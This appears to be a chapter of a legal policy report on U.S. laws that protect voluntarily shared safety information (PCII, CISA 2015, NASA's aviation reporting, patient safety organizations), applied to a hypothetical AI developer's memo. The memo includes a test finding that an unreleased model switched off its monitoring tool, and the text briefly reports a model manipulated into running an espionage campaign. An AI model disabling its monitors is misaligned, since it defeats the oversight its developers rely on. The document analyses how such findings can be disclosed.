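The state appeals court rejected this argument in February 2009 in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*. McAdams wrote for the court that the act distinguishes those who submit information from those who receive it. The ban on release under state law applies to information "if provided to a State or local government". The county had made the map and sent it to DHS, so DHS had not provided it to the county.

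The judges found the same distinction throughout the rules, which describe the duties of governments "receiving" protected information. The county's reading would also have prevented it from using its own map for ordinary business, because the map would have been PCII, which a state or local government may use only to protect infrastructure or to pursue crimes.

Because the court found that the act did not apply, it did not decide whether the act overrides California's records law. It then considered whether the state law itself let the county keep the map secret for security reasons. The county argued that terrorists could use the map to find the pipelines that carry water from the Hetch Hetchy reservoir. The coalition's expert replied that the map showed only the strips of land above the pipelines, and that their location was available elsewhere. The county had also sold the map to 18 buyers,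 three of them private. The court ordered the county to release the map, and the Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009) records that the county complied that year.

A lawyer for the county complained to the California Planning & Development Report that the decision created a "gaping loophole", because anyone could now get protected information from the party that had submitted it. He was right that the county could have to release a map that DHS had to keep secret. But on the county's reading, any local government could avoid releasing a file under its own records law by sending it to DHS. The trial judge had asked why the assessed value of a family home should become secret in this way.

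The loophole is smaller for a private company, because public-records laws don't apply to its files. But the decision matters to the AI developer in the example, which wants to send its memo to a state agency. If the agency receives the memo from the program, it may not release the memo under the state's public-records law. If the developer sends the memo directly, the agency has not received PCII and can withhold only what the state's ordinary exemptions cover.

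### The objection that companies could hide hazards

The main objection to the bill in 2002 was that a company could hide a hazard by submitting information about it. McAdams cites a legal treatise that calls the clause on public disclosure "hotly contested". He also quotes a 2006 article by the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who argued that firms can't use DHS as a "black hole" for information "that would otherwise have come to light".

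The exceptions mostly support Bagley. Suppose the managers of a chemical plant know that a saboteur could easily rupture one of its tanks. If another law requires them to report the weakness, they must still do so, and that law's regulator can use what it receives. If an inspector discovers the weakness, she can order repairs. If someone ruptures the tank, injured neighbours can still question the staff and demand the maintenance records.

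If no law required a report and nobody outside the plant knew about the tank, the public would not learn of the danger whether or not the managers submitted the information. With a submission, the government would at least know of the danger and could warn other plants.

The objection is stronger for the company's analysis. If DHS's rules on retained copies are applied as written, submitting the managers' written assessment of the tank would keep it out of the neighbours' lawsuit, much as an evidentiary privilege would.

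The act also restricts officials who learn about the danger only from the submission. They can't use it to start regulatory proceedings against the plant. They can issue a public warning, but they must take appropriate steps to conceal the source and details specific to the plant. Such a warning could help other plants but leave the neighbours unaware of which tank is dangerous. If the managers ignore the problem, officials can pass the report to criminal investigators or to Congress, but neither step is likely to get the tank repaired quickly.

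### How much companies have used the program

Companies showed little interest in the program in its early years, whether to hide hazards or to report them. *Information Sharing* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the program's first two years and counted 289 submissions by January 2006. The program had validated 266, rejected 14 and was still reviewing eight, and the submitter had withdrawn the remaining one. Most of the rejected or withdrawn submissions lacked the express statement or did not meet the legal definition.

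DHS had trained about 750 people to handle the reports, but it had not used any of them to issue a warning. It had not decided what information it needed or how it would use it. Companies therefore saw clear risks in submitting and few benefits. They also worried that:

- the program could share a report within the federal government without asking them;
- they could submit only to DHS, and not to agencies they already trusted;
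- no court had yet ruled on the act's protections;
- the criminal penalties did not cover contractors or state officials.

The auditors found some evidence that the protections encouraged reporting. DHS's cybersecurity staff described information that had been important in investigating an incident and that its owners would not have provided without the act. A state refused to share information about dams unless the government could protect it. After the state submitted it to the program, federal officials used it to develop general advice on dam security. These are only two cases, and both come from officials who wanted the information, but they suggest that the act made a difference when an agency had a specific use in mind.

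DHS accepted GAO's recommendations and issued its final rules that September, as GAO later recorded. The rules now let designated employees at other federal agencies receive reports, which addresses one of the complaints. But the program can still share reports among federal agencies without the submitter's consent, and the act's criminal penalty still covers only federal employees. GAO's figures are 20 years old, so they show why the program started slowly but not how much companies use it now.

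### Whether AI developers and data centres count

The act defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems so vital that their destruction or incapacity would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition names no industries. A 2006 draft of the government's infrastructure plan listed information technology as a critical sector, but belonging to a critical sector does not show that a company's systems are vital.

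A data centre that runs essential software for hospitals, banks or power companies has a good claim to meet this definition. A data centre that only trains new models has a weaker claim, because its loss would delay the developer's products but not interrupt electricity or medical care. For the same reason, advanced models alone do not make an AI developer critical infrastructure.

A developer can also rely on the broader term "protected system", which covers any computer system or software that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility. If a power company uses a model to control its plant, the model could be a protected system even if the developer's own offices and computers are not critical infrastructure.

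### The example memo

It is doubtful whether Part A, the finding that an unreleased model switched off its monitor in tests, qualifies for protection, because no power plant or hospital depends on the model yet. The developer could argue that it intends to sell the model to such customers, and that the act covers "potential" interference as well as actual attacks. This argument would be much stronger if the tests had simulated a customer's network, and stronger still if the released model had switched off a monitor at a hospital. The program therefore suits a report of danger to working infrastructure better than an early warning from the laboratory, although the early warning could prevent more harm.

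Protection for parts B and C, the test method and the training details, depends largely on whether part A qualifies. The rules protect material that is reasonably necessary to explain qualifying information or put it in context, so if part A qualifies, the account of how engineers found the fault and what caused it probably does too. Otherwise, it's hard to see how parts B and C relate to infrastructure security.

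Part D, which names the outsiders who tried to copy the model, could qualify for the program if they attacked a data centre that essential services depend on. But someone can copy a model without interrupting anything, and in that case CISA 2015 is probably a better fit.

The developer could submit the whole memo, since it would be protected during the program's review, and should ask for its return if the program rejects it. If the program validates the memo, it could share it with the state agency, but the agency could not use it to bring a civil case for deceptive advertising. The act would not protect a copy that the developer sent directly to its rival. DHS could instead warn other developers about the fault without naming the company that reported it.

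## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects technical information about attacks and security weaknesses. Unlike the PCII program, it applies whether or not the information concerns critical infrastructure, and it covers sharing between companies as well as with government. The AI developer in the example could therefore try to use it when sharing the memo with the federal agency, the state agency and the rival.

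Congress passed the act in December 2015 and limited it to about ten years. Sharing under the act is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no duty under the act to respond to it.

### Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures

The act protects only two kinds of information. The first is a cyber threat indicator, which means information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

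- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic from someone probing a network for weaknesses;
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a security vulnerability;
- a security vulnerability, or unusual activity that suggests one exists;
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- malicious command and control, by which an attacker directs other people's machines from a distance;
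- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

The second is a defensive measure, which is a technique, device, procedure or other measure that someone applies to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability. One example is a filter that blocks email from a known criminal server. The term excludes measures that damage or break into another organisation's system without its consent, so it does not cover a company that hacks its attacker in return.

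Since 2022 these definitions have been in section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, and the act's own section now refers to them there. Their scope depends on three other terms defined in section 650. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its data. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer's terms of service. A security control is a safeguard against such unauthorised efforts. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

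### Personal data and permitted channels

Before a company shares an indicator, it must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by running software that removes the information. In their guidance, DHS and the Justice Department give the example of a phishing email. The sender's address and the malicious link are directly related to the threat, but the names of the employees who received the email usually are not. A company that misses a name despite a proper review has not broken this rule.

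The act lets a company share with any other company and with any federal, state or local agency. To get the act's protection from lawsuits, a company that shares electronically with the federal government must normally use the process that DHS runs, which accepts reports by email, web form or automated feed. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, and for a regulated company that tells its own federal regulator about a threat. After notifying Congress, the president may designate another civilian department to run an additional channel.

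DHS passes what it receives to other departments. The U.S. Code lists seven "appropriate Federal entities": the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Prosecutors and intelligence officials may therefore see a report that a developer submits through the DHS channel. The act controls onward sharing mostly by limiting what officials may do with the information.

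### What each protection does and how a company can lose it

**Lawsuits over sharing.** Under U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the act. A judge must promptly dismiss such a suit, so the protection is an immunity, not an affirmative defence. A company loses it if it skips the privacy review, shares for a purpose other than cybersecurity, or emails a federal agency outside the DHS process when no exception applies. The immunity covers only the act of sharing, so the hospital could still sue over the harm and demand the developer's own copy of the memo.

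Private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up a market, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". If two developers read a warning about a vulnerability and then agree to postpone their releases, the act may protect the sharing of the warning but not the agreement.

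**Public-records laws.** Federal agencies must withhold indicators and defensive measures under Exemption 3 of FOIA, and the same information is exempt from state and local records laws. Because the exemption covers information that a company sends directly to a state agency, it closes the gap that the Santa Clara map case exposed in the PCII program. Unlike the PCII program, it doesn't require a company to put a special statement on the report. The exemption covers only the qualifying information, so an agency might have to release the rest of the document.

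**Trade secrets and privilege.** Giving an indicator or defensive measure to the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or any legal privilege. This provision mentions only the federal government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the protection as applying to "shared information" in general, but a developer that sends a trade secret to a rival should not rely on that broader reading. The developer needs a confidentiality agreement. The act also requires recipients to respect the sender's lawful restrictions on further sharing or use.

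**Use by regulators and police.** Federal agencies may use what they receive "solely" for listed purposes. These include:

- protecting systems and identifying threats or vulnerabilities;
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm;
- responding to serious threats to children;
- investigating and prosecuting crimes such as computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

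A separate clause bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's "lawful" activities, including through enforcement action. Agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may still use it to help write rules.

The word "lawful" weakens that clause, because a regulator that accuses a company of deceptive advertising is alleging unlawful activity. The FTC would still be limited to the listed purposes, which do not include consumer protection. A state agency that received the memo directly might not be, because the act says that state governments "may" use indicators for those purposes but omits the word "solely", so a state's lawyers could argue that other uses remain open. The act also does not protect a sender from prosecution. If a developer reports that its own agent broke into a computer, investigators may use the report to decide whether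 anyone committed computer fraud.

The protections therefore depend on the recipient:

| Recipient | Bar on suits over sharing | Public-records exemption | Limit on regulatory use | Non-waiver rule | Antitrust exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, through its official channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Another federal agency, by ordinary email | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
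| A state agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with more room for dispute | Not in the text | Not needed |
| A rival developer | Yes | Not needed | No | Not in the text | Yes |

### The example memo

Part D, the account names and network addresses of the outsiders who tried to copy the model, is the most likely to qualify. If those outsiders used stolen passwords or probed the developer's servers, their accounts and addresses identify a cybersecurity threat.

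But people can also copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. They can do this through an ordinary paid account. If they have broken only consumer terms of service, the act does not treat the copying as a cybersecurity threat. The developer would have a better case if they had used false identities to get around a block, or if they held business accounts, because the exclusion covers only consumer terms. Even then, the developer would have to show an unauthorised effort against its systems or data.

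Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there was a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he wanted Congress to add distillation attacks. Until it does, the engineer should explain in the memo how the outsiders got access and why it was unauthorised. She should remove the names of innocent customers whose accounts the outsiders took over. She should list only the suspicious accounts, since a longer list might count as a customer list and fall outside the antitrust exemption.

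An attack in which people misuse a model against someone else fits the act more easily. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's model into carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign, and Anthropic found the attack through its own monitoring. Information about the attackers' accounts, methods and targets would help to describe a cybersecurity threat in the ordinary sense.

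Part A, the finding that the model switched off a monitoring tool in tests, involves no human attacker, but the Act's definitions do not expressly require one. They cover "a method of defeating a security control" and count an attribute of software as a vulnerability if it could help defeat such a control. It doesn't matter that the model is unreleased or that the event happened in a laboratory. Part A therefore has a better chance of protection under the Act than under the PCII program.

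If the monitoring tool watched for unauthorised access to the developer's computers, the model defeated a security control by switching it off. If the tool checked the model's answers for dishonesty, it probably wasn't a security control, because it did not protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A judge might also conclude that by unauthorised efforts Congress meant efforts by people, or that a developer authorises whatever a model does in a test the developer has set up. The argument for part A is reasonable but untested, and a cautious lawyer would not base the whole memo on it.

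Part B, the test method, could be a defensive measure because it is a technique for detecting a vulnerability, but only if the fault in part A counts as one. A test for a model's willingness to lie would again be hard to fit within the definition.

The word "necessary" is the main obstacle to protecting part C, the training details. One sentence about the cause may be necessary to describe the vulnerability, but a full account of the training data and methods almost certainly isn't. The act would not protect the unnecessary details from a FOIA request, so the developer would have to rely on Exemption 4.

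The engineer would therefore do better to split the memo. She could send a short technical notice through the DHS channel, containing part D, how the model switched off the tool, and the test that detects the fault. She could send the fuller explanation to selected recipients under a confidentiality agreement.

### What the definition would need to say

The act does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service, as cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress could clearly cover model misbehaviour by adding an item to the act's list of indicators, such as "behaviour of an AI system, in testing or in use, that disables, evades or deceives a safeguard on that system, whether or not any person directed it".

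That addition would not be enough on its own. The act authorises sharing only for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. A company that warned a rival about a deceptive model might have another purpose, such as preventing bad medical advice. Congress would have to widen that definition too, and make clear that safeguards on a model's behaviour count as security controls. The act's definitions also matter elsewhere, because a bill on sharing among AI developers borrows them.

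A broad definition could also keep too much information from the public, because almost any disappointing test result could count as a "deceived safeguard" that agencies would have to withhold. Congress could reduce this problem by covering only behaviour that could cause serious harm, or by letting agencies publish findings without the developer's name.

### Whether the act increases sharing

There is little evidence that the act increases sharing. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, the DHS feed through which participants' computers exchange indicators. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the feed had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

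The act's protections did not change during those years, so they were evidently not enough to sustain the feed. But the figures don't show that the act failed. Companies also share directly with each other and through industry groups, and many outdated addresses may be less useful than one good warning. There is also no comparable count of what companies would have shared without the act.

Audits of federal agencies have mostly measured compliance. GAO reported in 2023 that all seven agencies had developed the policies and procedures the act requires for receiving and sharing information. With those procedures in place, a company might still decide that sharing is not worth the risk.

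No agency or researcher seems to have published figures for either of the two periods when the act lapsed, which could have provided a natural experiment. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse appeared to have had a limited effect on sharing, but gives no numbers. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in the absence of a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

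Daniel's account is informative because his members share threat data for a living and he supports renewal, which gave him a reason to report a larger effect. But established members of a sharing group already have contracts, trained staff and habits. A company that has never shared anything, such as a young AI developer, may be more sensitive to legal doubt, and it would not appear in his figures if it stayed out of the group. He also noted that DHS's cybersecurity agency had issued fewer alerts over the year, which he blamed on cuts in staff and money. It would therefore be hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of those cuts by counting alerts during the lapses.

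Industry groups make much stronger claims. In a letter of 1 November 2026, 35 business associations argued that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telephone networks. The FBI praised the cooperation between companies and government in that case. But the law firm doesn't show that the companies would have refused to cooperate without the act, and its clients benefit from the act's protections.

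GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, is more independent but also reports opinions. GAO reviewed literature, interviewed officials and specialists, and held a multi-day expert meeting. Multiple experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for people who defend networks with AI. The report includes better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options, which GAO does not present as recommendations.

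According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily. They thought AI-specific threats were difficult to report under a law written before generative AI. Both points match the problems with parts A and C of the memo, and suggest that renewing the act in its present form would help AI developers less than it would help banks and power companies.

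### Two lapses and a third deadline

The act first expired on 30 September 2025. Work on a replacement was under way, but Congress had not passed an extension when a government shutdown began at midnight. The protections lapsed from 1 October until 12 November, when Congress included a short extension in the bill that reopened the government. That extension ended on 30 January 2026, and the protections lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February, according to dates that Bureaucracy Times takes from official guidance.

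The next extension lasted until 30 September 2026. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that it changed only the expiry date, not the definitions or conditions. Congress then moved the date to 11 December in another temporary funding bill. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. President Trump signed it on 2 September.

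If the act lapses, it still protects information that companies shared while it was in force. Sharing remains legal during a lapse, but the act does not protect new reports, so a company that makes one must rely on other laws, such as Exemption 4 and ordinary antitrust rules, and on its contracts.

Congress can cover a lapse retroactively. Wiley Rein describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry in September 2025. But a lawyer advising a client during a lapse can't know whether Congress will do this again. The safest advice is to wait before sharing information, although a warning about an active attack may be useless a week later.

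In early December 2026, Congress had not agreed on what would happen after 11 December. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Some Democrats wanted any new funding bill to restrict spending on the war with Iran. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes another temporary bill as apparently inevitable and reports that the White House had suggested one that could run until 31 March.

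Past funding bills have extended the act, so another extension of a few months seems most likely. But the dispute over Iran, which is unrelated to cybersecurity, could cause a third lapse.

### Senator Paul's objection

Most members of Congress who have worked on the act want to renew it for longer. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has been the main obstacle in the Senate. He wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" or threatening Facebook.

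Paul's complaint stems from attempts by DHS's cybersecurity agency, during the Biden administration, to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing that agency with the act, which has the same initials. The act's text better supports Peters. It gives officials no power over what people post, and its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes speech protected by the First Amendment. Paul could reply that officials and technology companies can misuse a close relationship whatever the statute says. That is a reason to pass his amendment, but it doesn't show that the protections for sharing are flawed.

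Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the act through fiscal 2035. One makes no other changes, while the other would also have restored the liability protections for the period of the first lapse and renamed the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act, ending the confusion over initials. Paul cancelled a committee meeting last year at which Peters expected members to consider renewal.

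The November 2026 elections may remove this obstacle. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Paul will lose the committee chair. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsored his simple ten-year extension. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to update the definitions for AI.

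### Section 1706 of the House defence bill

Supporters have also tried to renew the act through the annual defence bill, which would not depend on Paul's committee. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Section 1706 would extend the act through 2035. The 35 associations that wrote to Congress in November, including groups for banks, electricity companies and manufacturers, asked negotiators to keep the extension in the final bill.

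Section 1706 would also update the act. MeriTalk reports that it would:

- add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure;
- revise the government's procedures and guidance for sharing;
- address AI that organisations use strictly for cybersecurity;
- require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators and defensive measures in real time;
- require it to maintain the ability to give voluntary technical help to recipients outside the federal government.

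These changes seem to treat AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders. A definition of AI would not by itself make a model's misbehaviour a cyber threat indicator, so part A of the memo would probably remain as doubtful. The longer term would help the developer more, by letting it set up a sharing arrangement without checking the expiry date every few months.

The section's prospects depend on the rest of the defence bill. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, after Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the overall level of spending. By early December some lawmakers feared that Congress would fail to pass a defence bill for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Negotiators were considering whether to attach it to the next temporary funding bill, but some lawmakers responsible for spending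 opposed the idea.

### Why GOLD EAGLE is said to depend on the act

The act is directly connected to AI through GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury Department's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), several industry associations told House leaders that the administration had "made clear" that GOLD EAGLE depends on the act's protections, and that the program would be "fundamentally at risk" without them.

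The associations wanted an extension, so their account of the administration's view deserves some caution, but the legal reasoning is easy to follow. A company that reports an unrepaired flaw tells competitors and officials how to attack its customers. It would want an antitrust exemption for exchanges with competitors, and a public-records exemption so that nobody could obtain the report with a FOIA request. The act provides both, and a software flaw fits its definition of a cyber threat indicator much better than a model's misconduct does.

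The act's protection for a submission to GOLD EAGLE would depend partly on how it was sent. Treasury is one of the seven departments that receive indicators from DHS, but a company that emails a report of a flaw straight to Treasury would normally lose the bar on lawsuits. To keep it, the company would have to use the DHS process or qualify for an exception, unless the president had designated Treasury to run its own channel.

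## Protected safety reports in aviation and hospitals

The laws on critical infrastructure and cyber threats deal mainly with attacks. Parts A and C of the example memo describe a fault and its cause, which is closer to what a pilot or nurse reports after a mistake. Aviation and medicine each have a protected channel for such reports. NASA receives reports from pilots and removes the names, while hospitals send reports to outside organizations under an evidentiary privilege.

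### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but NASA (2021) notes in a presentation that there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines.

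The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in spring 1975. The FAA originally promised not to discipline people who reported an incident within five days. After six months, nobody had sent a report, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the program would work only if someone else received the reports.

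The FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which studies aviation but does not license pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA had already promised leniency, so the change of recipient probably explains much of this response. Stronger immunity, which an FAA official insisted on while the two agencies were setting up the system, also contributed.

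The White House's October 2026 order on AI incidents has the opposite arrangement, because the FTC's chairman helps lead the body that demands the reports.

### How NASA removes names

Suppose that a pilot mishears a controller and climbs above her assigned altitude. She reports it to NASA on paper or online.

1. Screening. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the power to fix it.

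2. Questions. The pilot's name and contact details are on a detachable identification strip, so an analyst can telephone her.

3. Return of the strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time, returns it to her and keeps no copy.

4. Removal of names. Analysts delete anything that could identify her or the other people in the report. They also remove the names of companies, according to a second presentation by NASA (2021).

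5. Publication. Some reports go into a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

NASA then has little left that a court or a FOIA requester could use against the pilot. The FAA has agreed not to ask for reports or for information that might reveal who sent them. The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

Confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It leaves the names in both kinds of report, so the system is much better suited to near misses than to crashes.

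### When a pilot escapes a penalty

A regulation forbids the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement actions, except over crimes and accidents. But the FAA may learn of the pilot's mistake in another way, such as from the controller. In that case it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
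- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that she filed a report. The waiver therefore gives her a reason to report a mistake that others may have noticed, and removing names makes it safer to report one that nobody else noticed.

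### Safety data that airlines send to the FAA

Airlines also send safety information to the FAA itself. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, for example, airline employees report safety problems, which the airline shares with the FAA. NASA does not anonymize these reports, so their protection comes from a 1996 statute, section 40123 of title 49 of the U.S. Code.

The statute forbids the FAA from disclosing voluntarily supplied safety or security information once its head has made certain findings, chiefly that disclosure would discourage people from supplying such information and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety duties. Under *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, part 193 in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA normally proposes to protect a type of information, invites public comments and then publishes an order. In an emergency it can issue an order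 without prior notice, but that order usually lasts no more than 60 days.

An airline can read the order before it sends any information, and anything it sends while the order is in force stays protected after the order ends. This makes the protection more predictable than that of Exemption 4.

The FAA may still disclose protected information to correct a continuing danger or to carry out a criminal investigation. It can share the information with other agencies that promise in writing to protect it. Part 193 does not restrict enforcement, so an airline must check each program's separate policy.

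In 2024, Congress extended the statute's ban on disclosure to third parties that receive information from the FAA and added an express reference to Exemption 3 (U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*). Neither change created a privilege in lawsuits.

### The Comair reports

The lack of a privilege mattered after a Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. Lawyers suing the airline demanded reports that its employees had filed through the Aviation Safety Action Program. Comair conceded that Congress had not expressly created a privilege but asked the court to read one into section 40123, arguing that the program would otherwise "wither and die".

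In February 2008, the federal trial judge, Karl Forester, ruled that Comair had to give the plaintiffs the reports. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), a law firm's summary, explains that the court read the statute as a limit on release to the general public, which did not cover giving the reports to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order. The court said that if this endangered safety, airlines should ask Congress or the FAA to change the rules. Comair handed over the reports the following month, according to AIN (2008).

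The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union had filed briefs supporting Comair, according to Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). Their fears seem to have been exaggerated, since the program still existed in 2024, when Congress told the FAA to make sure part 193 covered it. But its survival doesn't show that employees' reports stayed as candid after the ruling.

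### What the aviation reports have changed

NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. It had sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports.

NASA's briefing credits alerts with some specific changes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a usable route. After another, the FAA discovered that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting, and arranged a correction. A third alert, about Charlotte airport, was less useful because the airport already knew about the problem, which came from a controller's mistaken instructions. NASA has no power to order fixes, so each one depends on someone else's cooperation.

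The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. An increase could result from more mistakes, more flights, an easier form or greater trust in NASA, and several people may report the same event. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset. To find out whether flying had become safer, a researcher would need accident rates from records that don't depend on who chose to report.

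### Patient safety organizations and the privilege

The Institute of Medicine report *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, mostly because of faulty systems rather than reckless staff. Hospitals had little incentive to share written analyses of their errors, because patients' lawyers might obtain them. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

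Under the act, a hospital can contract with a patient safety organization, which collects reports of errors, looks for causes and advises its members. Most of these organizations are private, and a federal health agency keeps the official list, which had 108 organizations in 2023. Health insurers, regulators and licensing bodies cannot be listed, so the organization that receives a hospital's reports has no power to close it down.

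The act protects "patient safety work product". Kentucky Supreme Court's *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) quotes the definition, which has three main parts:

- data, reports and analyses that a hospital or other care provider prepares for a patient safety organization and actually sends to it;
- material that the organization itself develops for patient safety work;
- the deliberations and analysis of the provider's own system for collecting such information.

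Material in the first two groups must also be able to improve care. Litigants and regulators generally can't obtain work product by subpoena or through discovery, and it is exempt from disclosure under FOIA. People who knowingly or recklessly leak identifiable work product face a civil penalty, which was up to $11,000 per violation at the time of the Kentucky case.

The act does not protect patients' medical records, bills and other original records, or anything a hospital collects or keeps separately. Sending a copy to a patient safety organization does not make these privileged. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two labels look alike, the patient's lawyers can still get the medical chart, but not the analysis of the labels that the hospital wrote for the organization.

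### Records that state law already requires

Much of the litigation has concerned reports that a hospital puts into the protected system even though state law requires it to keep them.

In *Tibbs*, Luvetta Goff died of complications from elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital. A surgical nurse filed an incident report the same day through the hospital's patient safety system. The hospital kept no separate incident report, and it claimed the privilege when Goff's estate demanded the nurse's report.

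A lower court had limited the privilege to documents containing a "self-examining analysis". Kentucky's Supreme Court rejected that limit because the act also covers some of the data behind an analysis. But it held that the information normally found in an incident report was not privileged. State regulations required hospitals to keep such reports, and a hospital could not make them secret by filing them only in a protected database. The trial judge could privately separate the incident-report information from any privileged analysis.

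Only three of the six judges joined that reasoning. Two dissented, and Justice Lisabeth Abramson wrote that letting judges sift through safety data would discourage hospitals from taking part. The Illinois courts had protected similar reports in 2012, when a state regulator demanded Walgreens' records of three pharmacists' medication errors. Walgreens had no other incident reports on such errors either, but the Illinois court identified no state law requiring it to keep any.

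Kentucky's court returned to the question in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016) and held that documents a hospital collects or develops solely for a patient safety organization are privileged, although the hospital must still meet its other reporting duties. The law firm Horty Springer's summary, *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), describes the ruling as a retreat from the narrow reading in *Tibbs*.

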